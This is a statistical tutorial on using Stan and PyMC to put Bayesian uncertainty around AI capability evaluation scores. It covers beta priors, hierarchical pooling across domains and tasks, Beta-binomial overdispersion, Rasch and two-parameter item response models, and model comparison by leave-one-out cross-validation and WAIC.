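# Bayesian Modelling of AI Capability Evaluations with Stan and PyMC: What It Gains and How Priors Can Mislead

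## Evaluation scores, Bayesian inference and the two tools

An AI capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, such as repairing faulty software, breaking into a computer in a controlled exercise or answering graduate-level chemistry questions. The result is usually reported as a single percentage, and Bayesian modelling puts a range of uncertainty around it. The analyst writes equations for how the passes and failures could have arisen, states which success rates were plausible before the test, and computes which remain plausible after it. Stan and PyMC are free programming tools that do the computation. The uncertainty matters because developers and regulators base decisions on evaluation results, such as requiring stronger safeguards once a system reaches a set level of skill, and the data are often limited.

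### The shape of the data

Behind the percentage is a table with one row per attempt. A task is one item of the evaluation, and an attempt is one run of an AI system on it. Here is an invented fragment:

| AI system | Domain | Task | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cybersecurity | 1 | 1 | pass |
| A | cybersecurity | 1 | 2 | fail |
| A | cybersecurity | 2 | 1 | fail |
| A | coding | 3 | 1 | pass |
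| B | cybersecurity | 1 | 1 | pass |
| B | coding | 3 | 1 | pass |

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, describes evaluation data as nested. Repeated attempts sit inside tasks, tasks inside subdomains and subdomains inside domains, and several AI systems are usually tested on the same tasks. The number of rows is therefore a poor guide to the amount of information. Ten tasks with ten attempts each give a hundred rows, but if the system fails the same tasks every time, those rows provide little more information about its general skill than ten would.

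The tables are often small, partly because good tasks are expensive to write. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give the example of CUAD, a test of contract reading. Law students annotated its 510 documents and experienced attorneys reviewed them, at an estimated cost of $2 million. The paper also cites MLE Bench, which has 75 machine-learning competitions, AIME, which has 15 competition mathematics problems, and FrontierMath, which has around 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems each. Any big benchmark can similarly become a collection of small ones when its results are split by skill.

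Running the system can also be expensive. Luettgau and colleagues point out that an agent, an AI system that works through a long task with tools, may use hundreds of dollars' worth of computation on a single task. They built their framework with evaluations of fewer than 20 data points in mind. At that size, a score of 70% is compatible with a wide range of underlying abilities.

### From prior to posterior

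If an AI system attempts 10 tasks once each and passes 7, the simplest statistical model (a set of equations for how the results arose) treats the attempts as independent, each with the same unknown success probability, θ. Bayesian inference then needs two inputs.

The prior is a probability distribution over θ that expresses what the analyst assumes before seeing the data. A uniform prior makes every value between 0 and 1 equally plausible. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data for each possible value of θ. For 7 passes and 3 failures it is proportional to θ⁷(1−θ)³, which is tiny near 0 and near 1 and peaks at 0.7. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution of θ given the data:

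p(θ | data) = p(data | θ) × p(θ) / p(data)

The denominator only rescales the curve so that the total probability is 1. With a uniform prior, the posterior is θ⁷(1−θ)³ divided by the area under that curve. The area is 1/1320, so the posterior density is 1320 θ⁷(1−θ)³.

This curve belongs to a standard family, the beta distributions. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1). The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1) and the posterior here is Beta(8, 4). In general, a Beta(a, b) prior followed by k passes and m failures gives a Beta(a+k, b+m) posterior, so updating just means adding the counts to a and b. Statisticians call such a prior conjugate because the posterior belongs to the same family.

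The mean of Beta(8, 4) is 8/12, or 0.67, slightly closer to one half than the raw 0.70. The central 95% of the distribution, called a 95% credible interval, runs from 0.39 to 0.89. The same curve also gives the probability that θ lies in any other range. For example, the probability that θ exceeds 0.8 is about 0.16.

With only ten attempts, the prior has a lot of influence. An analyst who expected a success rate of around 20% might start from Beta(2, 8), which counts for as much as ten earlier attempts with two passes. The same 7 passes in 10 then give Beta(9, 11), with a mean of 0.45. Had the system passed 700 attempts in 1,000, the two priors would have given means of 0.700 and 0.695, so the choice between them would hardly matter. Bayesian analysis has the most to offer when an evaluation is small, but that is also when a badly chosen prior does the most damage.

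### Credible and confidence intervals

Most error bars in science are confidence intervals. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, over many repeated datasets, produces intervals containing the true value 95% of the time. That 95% is not the probability that a particular interval contains the true value. A 95% credible interval does give that probability, assuming the prior and the statistical model are right. Bowyer and colleagues note that people commonly read confidence intervals as if they were credible intervals.

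Confidence and credible intervals can be almost identical. For 7 passes in 10, the Wilson score interval, a good confidence interval for proportions, runs from 0.40 to 0.89, and the credible interval under a uniform prior runs from 0.39 to 0.89. In a case this simple, the main advantage of the Bayesian interval is that it is easier to interpret. The two approaches differ more on datasets with nested structure, where a suitable confidence interval may be hard to find.

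An analyst can also judge credible intervals by their coverage, the frequentist measure of how often a method's intervals contain the true value over repeated datasets. Coverage can be measured by simulating data for which the true value is known. If the true success rates follow the prior distribution and the likelihood is correct, 95% credible intervals have 95% coverage on average, but this is not guaranteed if the prior is wrong.

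### The logit

Realistic models add effects together: some systems are stronger, some tasks harder. Adding on the probability scale soon goes wrong, because a strong system on an easy task can end up with a success probability above 1. The usual fix is to do the adding on the logit scale, where

logit(p) = log(p / (1−p))

The quantity inside the logarithm is the odds of success. The logit is 0 for a probability of 0.5, about 0.85 for 0.7, about 2.2 for 0.9 and about 4.6 for 0.99. Probabilities below one half have negative logits. The scale is unbounded in both directions, so any sum of effects converts back to a valid probability.

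An increase of one logit raises a system's score from 50% to 73%, but from 95% only to 98%. This is often reasonable for test scores, since the last few tasks tend to be the hardest to solve. It also means that judging whether a prior on the logit scale is sensible requires converting it back into probabilities.

### What a probabilistic programming language does

The beta example has one unknown, and its posterior has a formula. A model of a real evaluation may have an unknown for each task, each domain and each AI system. The denominator in Bayes' rule is then an integral over dozens or hundreds of dimensions, which generally has no formula.

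A probabilistic programming language is a language, or a library inside an existing one, in which the analyst specifies a statistical model and the software does the computation. PyMC's introductory overview describes the aim as "automatic Bayesian inference on user-defined probabilistic models". The software normally returns a few thousand draws from the posterior, each containing a value for every unknown. To find the probability that a success rate exceeds 0.8, the analyst calculates the share of draws in which it is above 0.8.

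### Stan

Stan grew out of work on hierarchical models in Andrew Gelman's group at Columbia University, and its first version appeared in 2012. Carpenter, Gelman and colleagues (2017) explain in *Stan* how it differs from BUGS and JAGS, two older languages for Bayesian modelling. Those rely largely on Gibbs sampling, which updates the unknowns a few at a time. Stan uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the slope of the posterior to update them all at once. Stan's default version is the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS). Each NUTS step takes more computation than a Gibbs step, but when the posterior has a complicated shape, NUTS needs fewer steps to reach the same precision.

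Stan is a language of its own. The 7-in-10 model looks like this:

```stan
data {
  int<lower=0> n;                  // attempts: 10
  int<lower=0, upper=n> k;         // passes: 7
}
parameters {
  real<lower=0, upper=1> theta;
}
model {
  theta ~ beta(1, 1);              // prior
  k ~ binomial(n, theta);          // likelihood
}
```

The Stan Development Team's *Stan Reference Manual* describes the program as "defining a log density function conditioned on data", which here means the logarithm of prior times likelihood. The program contains no steps for estimating theta. The team's *CmdStan User's Guide* explains that software translates the program into C++ and compiles it. The sampler then calls the compiled code repeatedly. Most people run Stan from R or Python, through packages such as CmdStanR and CmdStanPy.

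The line with the prior is optional. If the analyst leaves it out, Stan uses a uniform distribution over all permitted values without warning. This changes nothing for theta, which lies between 0 and 1, but it gives an effect on the logit scale a flat prior over the entire number line, which few people would choose on purpose.

Carpenter and colleagues test Stan on a problem of the same form, with 2 successes in 10. The exact posterior under a uniform prior is Beta(3, 9), with a mean of 0.25. Stan does not use the closed-form solution that conjugate priors allow, so it estimates the posterior by sampling. Across four runs of 1,000 draws each, it estimated the mean as 0.25, with a simulation error of 0.003. The posterior standard deviation is about 0.12, roughly forty times larger. Running the sampler for longer would reduce the simulation error, but reducing the posterior standard deviation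 would require more evaluation data.

The Stan project released the current version, 2.39, on 19 May 2026. It added a fast approximation for models with many normally distributed hidden effects, with a warning that it may fail for some likelihoods. In a forum thread, *Planning the 2.40 release* (2026), the developers proposed releasing the next version in mid-September, but they then ran into delays. A build of the Stan Development Team's *RStan* from 12 November still had the version number 2.39.

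### PyMC, the formula packages and NumPyro

PyMC is a Python library that dates from the early 2000s. Abril-Pla, Andreani and colleagues (2023) describe its history in *PyMC*. Version 2.0, released in January 2009, used the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which proposes random moves and accepts or rejects them. A 2016 rewrite, described in a paper that year by John Salvatier, Thomas Wiecki and Christopher Fonnesbeck, added NUTS. The rewrite depended on Theano, a deep-learning library that could compute slopes automatically. After Theano's makers announced its end in 2017, the PyMC developers eventually took over a descendant of its code, which they now maintain as PyTensor.

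The same model in PyMC is shorter:

```python
import pymc as pm

with pm.Model():
    theta = pm.Beta("theta", alpha=1, beta=1)        # prior
    pm.Binomial("k", n=10, p=theta, observed=7)      # likelihood
    draws = pm.sample()
```

The word `observed` marks the data, and everything without it is an unknown. The analyst must give each unknown a distribution when creating it, so they cannot omit a prior by accident, although they can still choose a flat one.

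For most evaluation models the two tools should give the same posterior up to simulation error, so the analyst can choose whichever is more convenient. PyMC stores the model as a graph of linked variables, and Abril-Pla and colleagues stress that the same definition can be used both to fit the model and to generate simulated data. In Stan the analyst usually writes extra code to generate simulated data. PyMC can also sample yes-or-no unknowns, such as whether a particular task is broken, by using a different algorithm for them. Stan's sampler works only with continuous unknowns, so the analyst has to rewrite the model to sum over the two possibilities.

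Many analysts don't write Stan or PyMC code directly. The R package brms turns a one-line formula into a Stan model, and Bambi does the same in Python with PyMC. In both, `pass ~ 1 + (1 | task)` means an overall success rate on the logit scale plus an adjustment for each task. The formula doesn't include priors, and both packages use defaults unless the analyst overrides them, so a reader who sees only the formula doesn't know the whole model.

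PyMC changes quickly and had reached version 6.4.0 by 1 November 2026. According to PyMC's *What's Changed*, version 6.0 switched to a faster sampling package, nutpie, wherever the user has installed it. Nutpie tunes for 400 steps by default, compared with 1,000 for PyMC's own sampler, so the same script can run differently on two machines if only one has nutpie installed.

Some evaluation work in this field uses neither Stan nor PyMC. Luettgau and colleagues name NumPyro, a Python library built on Google's JAX, as a package for the sampling step. NumPyro users normally sample with NUTS too, and Abril-Pla and colleagues show that NumPyro's sampler can run on PyMC models. Lessons from NumPyro apply to Stan and PyMC despite the different syntax, because a prior that misleads in one of these tools misleads in all of them, and a posterior that NUTS samples poorly in Stan will generally cause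 trouble in the other two.

### The workflow

An analysis with any of these tools follows roughly the same order, though the analyst often returns to earlier steps. The analyst writes the model, then checks the prior by generating imaginary evaluation results from it before the real data come in. This catches mistakes that are hard to see in the code. For example, a normal prior with a standard deviation of 10 on the logit scale puts about two thirds of its probability on success rates below 1% or above 99%, even though it looks harmlessly vague. Next the analyst runs the sampler and reads its diagnostics, which show when separate runs give different results or when the sampler may have missed part of the posterior. If the diagnostics show no problems, the analyst generates imaginary results from the fitted model and compares them with the real table. There is something wrong with the model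 if, for example, it never reproduces the observed number of tasks with zero passes.

The last step is to report the posterior, along with the model and priors that produced it and the level of any interval. The level needs stating because defaults vary. Before version 6.0, PyMC's summaries showed the narrowest range holding 94% of the posterior. They now show an 89% interval that leaves equal probability on each side. For 7 passes in 10, that interval is 0.44 to 0.86, while the 95% interval, which an analyst has to request, is 0.39 to 0.89.

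## Writing evaluation results as a hierarchical model

The 7-in-10 example used the same success probability for every attempt. With nested data, most of the modelling work is deciding which groups (domains, tasks, AI systems) get their own success probability and how closely to tie those probabilities together.

### One rate, or one per domain

Suppose an AI system attempts 100 coding tasks, 20 cybersecurity tasks and 5 chemistry tasks, once each. The simplest model has one success rate p for all 125:

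k ~ Binomial(n, p)

As before, k is the number of passes in n attempts, and "~" means "has the distribution". Coding makes up four fifths of the data, so p is mostly a coding score, and nothing in the model allows the system to be worse at chemistry. An analyst can fix that with a separate rate for each domain j, each with its own prior:

k_j ~ Binomial(n_j, p_j)

Estimating each domain separately goes too far the other way, because it ignores evidence from the other domains. With a uniform prior, four passes in five chemistry tasks give a 95% credible interval from 36% to 96%, regardless of the results on the other 120 tasks. Yet a system that passes most coding and cybersecurity tasks is more likely to do well at chemistry than one that fails nearly everything.

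### Partial pooling

A hierarchical model sits between these extremes. It moves the rates to the logit scale and draws them from a shared normal distribution, whose centre and width are also unknown:

k_j ~ Binomial(n_j, p_j)

logit(p_j) = η_j

η_j ~ Normal(μ, τ)

The centre μ is the logit of the success rate in a typical domain, and τ is the between-group standard deviation. The model approaches the single-rate model as τ goes to 0 and the separate-rates model as τ grows very large.

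To see how the pooling works, take μ and τ as known for the moment. Let y_j be the raw logit of domain j, log(passes/failures). If there are enough passes and failures, y_j is roughly normal around the true η_j, with a sampling variance s_j² of about 1/passes + 1/failures. The log of the posterior for η_j is then, up to a constant,

−(y_j − η_j)² / (2s_j²) − (η_j − μ)² / (2τ²)

The peak is where the slope is zero, which means (y_j − η_j)/s_j² = (η_j − μ)/τ². Solving for η_j gives

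estimate = w_j × y_j + (1 − w_j) × μ, with w_j = τ² / (τ² + s_j²)

The weight on a domain's own data, w_j, is the between-group variance divided by the sum of the between-group variance and the sampling variance, s_j². The rest of the weight goes to the shared mean. The posterior variance is w_j × s_j², which is always smaller than the sampling variance.

The table below applies the formula to three domains that each have a raw score of 80%, in a test where the typical domain is at 50% (μ = 0).

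| Passes | Sampling variance | Weight if τ = 1 | Estimate if τ = 1 | Weight if τ = 0.3 | Estimate if τ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 1.25 | 0.44 | 65% | 0.07 | 52% |
| 16 of 20 | 0.31 | 0.76 | 74% | 0.22 | 58% |
| 80 of 100 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 79% | 0.59 | 69% |

The estimate for the domain with 100 tasks stays close to its observed score, while the estimate for the domain with five tasks moves much further toward the overall mean. If τ is small, the five-task domain's own results have little effect on its estimate.

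Pooling reduces the average error over many domains, because extreme scores on tiny samples are mostly luck, but it can still be wrong about any particular domain. If a system is exceptionally good at chemistry and fairly ordinary elsewhere, pooling will understate its chemistry skill when the chemistry test has only five tasks. Pooling is reasonable when the analyst has no prior reason to expect one domain to stand out from the rest. An evaluator who singled out chemistry because they suspected a specialised skill there should put that suspicion into the model.

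Unlike this derivation, the fitted model uses the binomial likelihood directly, so it can handle a domain with five passes in five, where the raw logit is infinite. It also estimates μ and τ along with everything else and averages over the uncertainty in both. With twenty domains the data constrain τ fairly well, but with two or three they constrain it very little, so the prior on τ largely sets the weights.

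Luettgau and colleagues fitted a model of this form to one AI system, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. It estimated scores of 47% for coding, with a 95% interval of 44% to 49%, and 84% for reasoning, with an interval of 83% to 85%. They warn that the standard errors of the raw averages are much narrower than these intervals and could make readers overconfident, but a bar of one standard error on each side is always about half as wide as a 95% interval. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals calculated from the same rounded scores are nearly the same as the model's, at 44% to 50% for coding and 83% to 85% for reasoning, because pooling has very little effect when there are thousands of questions.

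The overall score changes more. Averaging all 8,025 questions gives about 78%, because reasoning questions outnumber coding questions by five to one. The hierarchical estimate is midway between the two domains, and its interval covers both domains' intervals. Averaging the two domain scores would give a similar midpoint. The interval is wide because the model treats coding and reasoning as two examples from a larger population of domains, and two examples provide little information about a typical domain.

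Luettgau and colleagues also object that a paired t-test, which they treat as the conventional comparison, needs equal numbers of questions in each domain. That is true, but coding and reasoning questions don't come in pairs, and an unpaired test accepts unequal numbers.

### Adding AI systems, subdomains and tasks

The same step can be repeated at each level. For a comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o, Luettgau and colleagues split each domain into two benchmarks: MBPP (257 questions) and DS-1000 (1,000) for coding, and BoolQ (3,270) and RACE-H (3,498) for reasoning. With i for the AI system, j for the domain and k for the subdomain, the model is

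system_i ~ Normal(μ, σ_system)

domain_ij ~ Normal(system_i, σ_domain)

subdomain_ijk ~ Normal(domain_ij, σ_subdomain)

passes_ijk ~ Binomial(n_ijk, logit⁻¹(subdomain_ijk))

where logit⁻¹ converts a logit back into a probability. GPT-4o did better on DS-1000, with an interval of 47% to 53% against 34% to 40%, and on BoolQ, with 80% to 83% against 75% to 78%. Ordinary t-tests had picked out the same two benchmarks. The gain here is mostly convenience, since one model produces every estimate together and a third AI system only needs another index.

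In this structure every domain effect belongs to a single AI system. If GPT-4o does badly on DS-1000, that doesn't lower the estimate for Claude on DS-1000 in particular, even though a hard benchmark is usually hard for everyone. When several AI systems attempt the same tasks, it makes more sense to cross the effects than to nest them:

logit(p_it) = μ + system_i + task_t

Each task now has one effect that all the systems share, so the model can estimate that effect using results from every system that attempted the task.

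Tasks need a level of their own whenever there are repeated attempts. Take J tasks with n attempts each. The variance of the average score is

v/J + m/(J × n)

where v is the variance of the success probabilities between tasks, and m is the average of p(1−p) within tasks. Say there are 10 tasks, the average score is 50%, v is 0.20 and m is 0.05, so that most tasks are nearly always passed or nearly always failed. One attempt per task gives a standard error of 15.8 percentage points. Ten attempts per task reduce it to 14.3, and infinitely many would reduce it to 14.1. An analyst who treated the hundred rows as independent would report 5 points.

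*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that more attempts also "cannot correct an unrepresentative task mix". The task level of the model supports conclusions about new tasks only if the tested tasks resemble a random sample from the same population, but benchmark designers usually choose tasks deliberately.

When prompts aren't already labelled by group, they can be grouped by clustering their text embeddings. Llewellyn and Gray do this in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, then fit a hierarchical model to the clusters. On tests of resistance to adversarial prompts, they report reductions in average error of 4% to 73%.

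The following PyMC model for one AI system has three levels, with attempts nested within tasks and tasks within domains. The data are arrays with one entry per task.

```python
import pymc as pm

with pm.Model():
    mu = pm.Normal("mu", mu=0, sigma=1.5)              # typical domain, in logits
    sd_domain = pm.HalfNormal("sd_domain", sigma=1)    # spread between domains
    sd_task = pm.HalfNormal("sd_task", sigma=2)        # spread between tasks

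    z_domain = pm.Normal("z_domain", mu=0, sigma=1, shape=n_domains)
    z_task = pm.Normal("z_task", mu=0, sigma=1, shape=n_tasks)

    domain = mu + sd_domain * z_domain
    task = domain[domain_of_task] + sd_task * z_task

    pm.Binomial("passes", n=attempts, logit_p=task, observed=passes)
    draws = pm.sample()
```

The code multiplies a standard normal variable by a standard deviation to get each effect. This "non-centred" form describes the same model as drawing the effect directly, and it is often easier to sample.

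Converting a domain's logit back into a probability gives the success rate on the median task in that domain, not the expected score. If the domain logit is 1 and the task standard deviation is 3, the median task has a success rate of 73%, but the average over all tasks is about 61%, because averaging on the probability scale pulls the result towards one half. To predict a benchmark score, the analyst has to average the success probabilities over tasks in each posterior draw.

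### Attempts that agree too often

The binomial likelihood treats repeated attempts at a task as independent once the success probability is fixed. If that probability is 50%, ten attempts have about a 0.2% chance of all passing or all failing, but agent evaluations often produce such results.

Luettgau and colleagues ran four AI systems on GAIA, a set of 165 assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and using tools, usually ten times per task. Of the 11,650 observations, 4,632 came from o1, 4,664 from o3-mini, 1,565 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 789 from GPT-4.5-preview. On most tasks a system either passed every attempt or failed every attempt, and intermediate pass rates were rare. Turkel, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *OpenGameEval*, a test of agents that build games in Roblox Studio. They gave 13 AI systems 16 attempts at each of 84 tasks, and in 54.7% of the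 1,092 system-task pairs, the system passed every attempt or failed every attempt.

Statisticians call the excess variation overdispersion. The Beta-binomial likelihood allows for it by giving each group of attempts its own success probability θ, drawn from a beta distribution around the predicted value p:

θ ~ Beta(κp, κ(1−p))

k ~ Binomial(n, θ)

The concentration κ controls how far θ strays from p. The analyst can integrate θ out, which leaves a distribution for k with the same mean as the binomial, np, but a larger variance:

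np(1−p) × [1 + (n−1)/(κ+1)]

As κ grows, the bracket approaches 1 and the distribution approaches the binomial. When κ is small, θ tends to be near 0 or 1 and the attempts mostly agree. At p = 0.5 and κ = 1, the chance that ten attempts all agree is 35%, compared with 0.2% under the binomial. The variance is 5.5 times the binomial value, so ten attempts give about as much information about p as 1.8 independent ones. With a single attempt per group, the bracket is exactly 1 whatever the value of κ, so estimating κ requires repeated attempts.

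For GAIA, Luettgau and colleagues modelled the logit of p as a sum of effects for the AI system, difficulty level, reasoning effort and individual task. More reasoning effort helped o3-mini at all three difficulty levels. It helped o1 on easy and medium tasks, but not clearly on hard ones. The estimated effects of reasoning effort for Claude and GPT-4.5 were near zero, but they don't show whether more effort would help, because both systems ran only with reasoning turned off.

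Luettgau and colleagues then compared this Beta-binomial model with a binomial version and with a binomial model that left out reasoning effort. The Beta-binomial model did best by WAIC, a measure of predictive accuracy explained below. They describe the binomial version as having no separate success probability for each task, but their equation for it includes the same task effect. The Beta-binomial model differs by allowing each combination of task, system and effort level to depart from the sum of its effects, as when one system always passes a task that similar systems always fail. Their prior also kept the spread between tasks fairly small, which may have left more variation for the beta distribution to account for.

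The comparison is weaker evidence about reasoning effort. The best model and the model without reasoning effort also use different likelihoods, so the gap between them reflects both differences. Comparing the two binomial models would be a cleaner test.

In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, a workshop paper at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, Buran and Čadek examined how the choice of likelihood affects the conclusions. They used AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a test of agents that work with many software tools. Their model has an ability for each AI system, a difficulty for each task and a single κ. The Beta-binomial version fitted much better than the binomial one on both benchmarks. The order of the systems hardly changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.995, but standard methods had substantially understated the uncertainty. This makes sense, because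 correcting for overdispersion mainly widens the intervals and leaves their centres roughly in place. With wider intervals, the claim that one system is better than its neighbour on the leaderboard may no longer hold.

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) shows how severe the understatement can be in a related problem, where language models repeatedly judge whether an answer is correct. The judgements are strongly correlated because they tend to repeat the same mistakes. Binomial intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers did not contain the value calculated from human labels in any of 42 settings. Beta-binomial intervals did far better and were about twelve times wider on one of the two datasets. But changing the likelihood doesn't guarantee good coverage, since these intervals still contained the value in only 57% of settings on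 the harder dataset.

### Separating ability from difficulty

The crossed model with one effect per AI system and one per task is already an item response model, under another name. Educational testing developed these models to compare students who sat different exams. The Rasch model writes

logit(p_it) = θ_i − b_t

where θ_i is now the ability of system i, in logits, and b_t is the difficulty of task t. A system has a 50% chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty changes nothing, so the analyst has to fix a zero point, for example by setting the average ability to 0.

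If every system attempts every task equally often, the Rasch model ranks them exactly as their raw scores do. This is because the only term in the log-likelihood that combines θ_i with the data is θ_i multiplied by the system's total number of passes. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measurement, calls this the sufficiency of sum scores. In *CWE-bench* (2026), a test of defensive security work, every agent attempted each of the 250 tasks four times, and the fitted abilities followed the pass rates.

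The model puts systems and tasks on a common scale. For *CWE-bench*, 66 tasks (95% interval 48 to 78) had an estimated difficulty above the strongest agent's ability, so the agent should fail them more often than not. The model can also compare systems that attempted different tasks, provided that enough tasks or systems overlap to link the two sets. For example, a score of 60% on the hard half of a benchmark indicates more ability than 60% on the easy half, and the model accounts for this by estimating each task's difficulty.

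The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a_t for each task:

logit(p_it) = a_t × (θ_i − b_t)

Discrimination, a_t, is how sharply a task separates strong systems from weak ones. A system one logit above a task's difficulty has a 73% chance of passing if a_t is 1 and a 95% chance if a_t is 3. The ranking now depends on passes weighted by discrimination, so a system can rank above another with fewer passes if the tasks it passes have higher discrimination.

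This flexibility requires data that evaluations often lack. Having many tasks helps to estimate a system's ability, but estimating a task's discrimination requires results from many systems. An AI evaluation may have only a dozen systems, whereas a school exam has thousands of students. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, ran simulations under 18,000 conditions based on six language-model benchmarks. They found that classical estimation methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The methods that did scale could give unreliable rankings and task parameters when there were few AI systems or their abilities were far from normally distributed.

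For example, Turkel and colleagues fitted a two-parameter model to the Roblox results, with an added level that groups the 13 systems' abilities into four families by developer. About four fifths of the variation in ability lay between families, so the systems' abilities are far from independent.

No system passed six of the tasks even once, so the data show only that every system's success probability on them is close to zero. A very high difficulty with low discrimination explains this just as well as a moderate difficulty with high discrimination. Under the main priors, the six tasks had estimated difficulties of about 2.3 and discriminations of about 6.3. Under much wider priors, the estimates were about 11.8 and 1.3. In both fits, all six ranked among the twelve most discriminating of the 84 tasks. An evaluator who kept the "most discriminating" tasks to build a shorter test would have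 chosen several that every system had failed on every attempt.

### Comparing models by how well they predict

We now have several candidate models for the same table. A common way to choose between them is to compare how well each predicts data not used to fit it. Fit to the table itself is a poor criterion because extra parameters nearly always improve it.

Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, measure this by the expected log predictive density, or elpd. Leave-one-out cross-validation estimates it as

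elpd = Σ log p(y_i | all data except y_i)

Each term is the log of the probability that the model assigns to data point i after being fitted to all the other data. Higher totals are better. Suppose the predicted success rate is 0.7 and the held-out result is ten passes in ten. A binomial model gives this result a probability of 0.028, a log score of −3.6, while a Beta-binomial with κ = 1 gives it 0.38, a log score of −1.0. If the held-out result is seven passes in ten, the binomial scores better, −1.3 against −2.8. Which likelihood has the higher total therefore depends on how common each kind of result is.

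Refitting the model once per data point would take too long, so Vehtari and colleagues approximate the results from a single fit. To approximate the fit without point i, they weight each posterior draw s in proportion to 1/p(y_i | draw s). Draws that explain point i well count for less, which undoes that point's influence. A few draws can get very large weights, so the method smooths the largest ones by fitting a Pareto distribution to them. If the shape parameter of that distribution, k̂, is above about 0.7, the approximation for point i is suspect, and the analyst should refit the model without that point or use a different check.

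WAIC, the widely applicable information criterion, estimates the same quantity by taking the log score on the data used for fitting and subtracting a penalty, the sum over data points of the posterior variance of log p(y_i). WAIC and leave-one-out agree when there is a lot of data. Vehtari and colleagues found leave-one-out more robust with weak priors or influential observations, and they consider WAIC unreliable when any single variance exceeds about 0.4.

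This matters for the GAIA result because Beta-binomial models are prone to that problem. If the software keeps a separate θ for every group of attempts and scores each count against its own θ, each count has largely determined the parameter used to predict it. Integrating θ out before calculating the score avoids this.

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) provides a second comparison, using leave-one-out. It tested whether ten inexpensive language models could rediscover 95 known software vulnerabilities, with four passes over each. The data are new, but Buran and Čadek are among the co-authors, so this isn't an independent replication of their result.

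The Rasch model with a Beta-binomial likelihood predicted best. The table shows how much lower the other models' elpds were, with the standard error of each difference in brackets.

| | Beta-binomial likelihood | Binomial likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Rasch | 0 (best) | 155.0 (21.4) |
| Two-parameter | 5.6 (6.3) | 110.4 (21.1) |

Allowing for overdispersion improves the Rasch model by about seven standard errors. Discrimination parameters appear to gain about 45 points under the binomial likelihood, but nothing under the Beta-binomial. They were probably absorbing some of the overdispersion. An analyst who had only tried binomial models might have concluded that the vulnerabilities differed in discrimination. (Simecek and colleagues' text describes a small κ as meaning that repeated passes agree less than independent ones would. Their formula implies the opposite.)

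Analysts also use leave-one-out cross-validation to decide whether to pool at all. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compares novices who had help from a language model with novices who had only the internet, on five laboratory tasks. The researchers used brms to fit models with independent effects for each task and models with partial pooling. They then used cross-validation to select a partially pooled model that also had an effect for each participant's skill.

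All of these comparisons depend on what "one data point" is. Ten separate pass-or-fail rows and a single count out of ten give the same binomial posterior, but leave-one-out removes one attempt in the former case and all ten in the latter. Their elpd values are not comparable, and they answer different questions:

| Left out | Question about the AI system | Evidence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | Will it pass this task if it tries again? | Its other attempts at the same task |
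| One system-task pair | Will it pass a task that other systems have attempted? | The other systems' results on that task |
| One task, for all systems | How will it do on a new task of a familiar kind? | Other tasks in the same family |
| One task family | How will it do on a new kind of task? | Other families only |

A model that gives every system-task pair its own rate would easily predict an eleventh attempt after ten passes, but it couldn't usefully predict results on a new task. *HoF-Bench* stores one count per pair, so its table shows how well the models predict a scanner's result on a vulnerability that other scanners have already been tested on. Neither this table nor the GAIA comparison establishes how well the models would predict results on unseen tasks.

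A deployment decision usually concerns new tasks, so leaving out whole tasks or families better matches the evaluator's question. The reweighting shortcut tends to fail there because removing all the data on a task changes the posterior for its effect too much. The analyst instead uses K-fold cross-validation, splitting the tasks into perhaps ten groups and refitting the model ten times, each time leaving out one group and predicting its results. Whole tasks, or whole families, have to stay together, because assigning rows to groups at random would put attempts at the same task on both sides of the split. *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013) notes that both WAIC and cross-validation need data divided into separate pieces, ideally conditionally independent ones.

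How much the family level matters varies between benchmarks. The 95 vulnerabilities in *HoF-Bench* come from eight code repositories in three main programming languages. When Simecek and colleagues gave the scanners an automatically written briefing on the code, the scanners found 71% to 100% of the JavaScript vulnerabilities but only 16% to 62% of those in C. A model fitted without any C code would probably predict the C results badly, even if it predicted held-out JavaScript results well. The 84 Roblox tasks share 11 game environments, but Turkel and colleagues found that results for tasks in the same environment were no more alike than results for tasks in different ones. Treating environments instead of tasks as the independent units increased the standard errors by only 6% on average.

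## How Stan and PyMC compute the posterior

Stan and PyMC fit every model in the last section with a sampler, which moves through the space of possible parameter values and records its position at regular intervals. It uses the slope of the log density (the logarithm of prior times likelihood) to determine each move. The warnings that Stan and PyMC print are hard to interpret unless you know roughly how the sampler works.

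### Why there is no formula

The beta prior's shortcut of adding counts doesn't work for a hierarchical model, which combines a binomial likelihood with a normal distribution on the logit scale. The posterior for the centre μ and the between-group standard deviation τ requires averaging over every possible logit η_j for each domain:

p(μ, τ | data) ∝ p(μ, τ) × Π_j ∫ Binomial(k_j | n_j, logit⁻¹(η_j)) × Normal(η_j | μ, τ) dη_j

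These integrals have no closed form in general. Simpler numerical methods, such as importance sampling, can work for very small models, but evaluating the density on a grid soon becomes impossible as the number of unknowns grows. The three-level PyMC model above has 56 unknowns for 3 domains and 50 tasks, so a grid with ten values for each would have 10⁵⁶ points.

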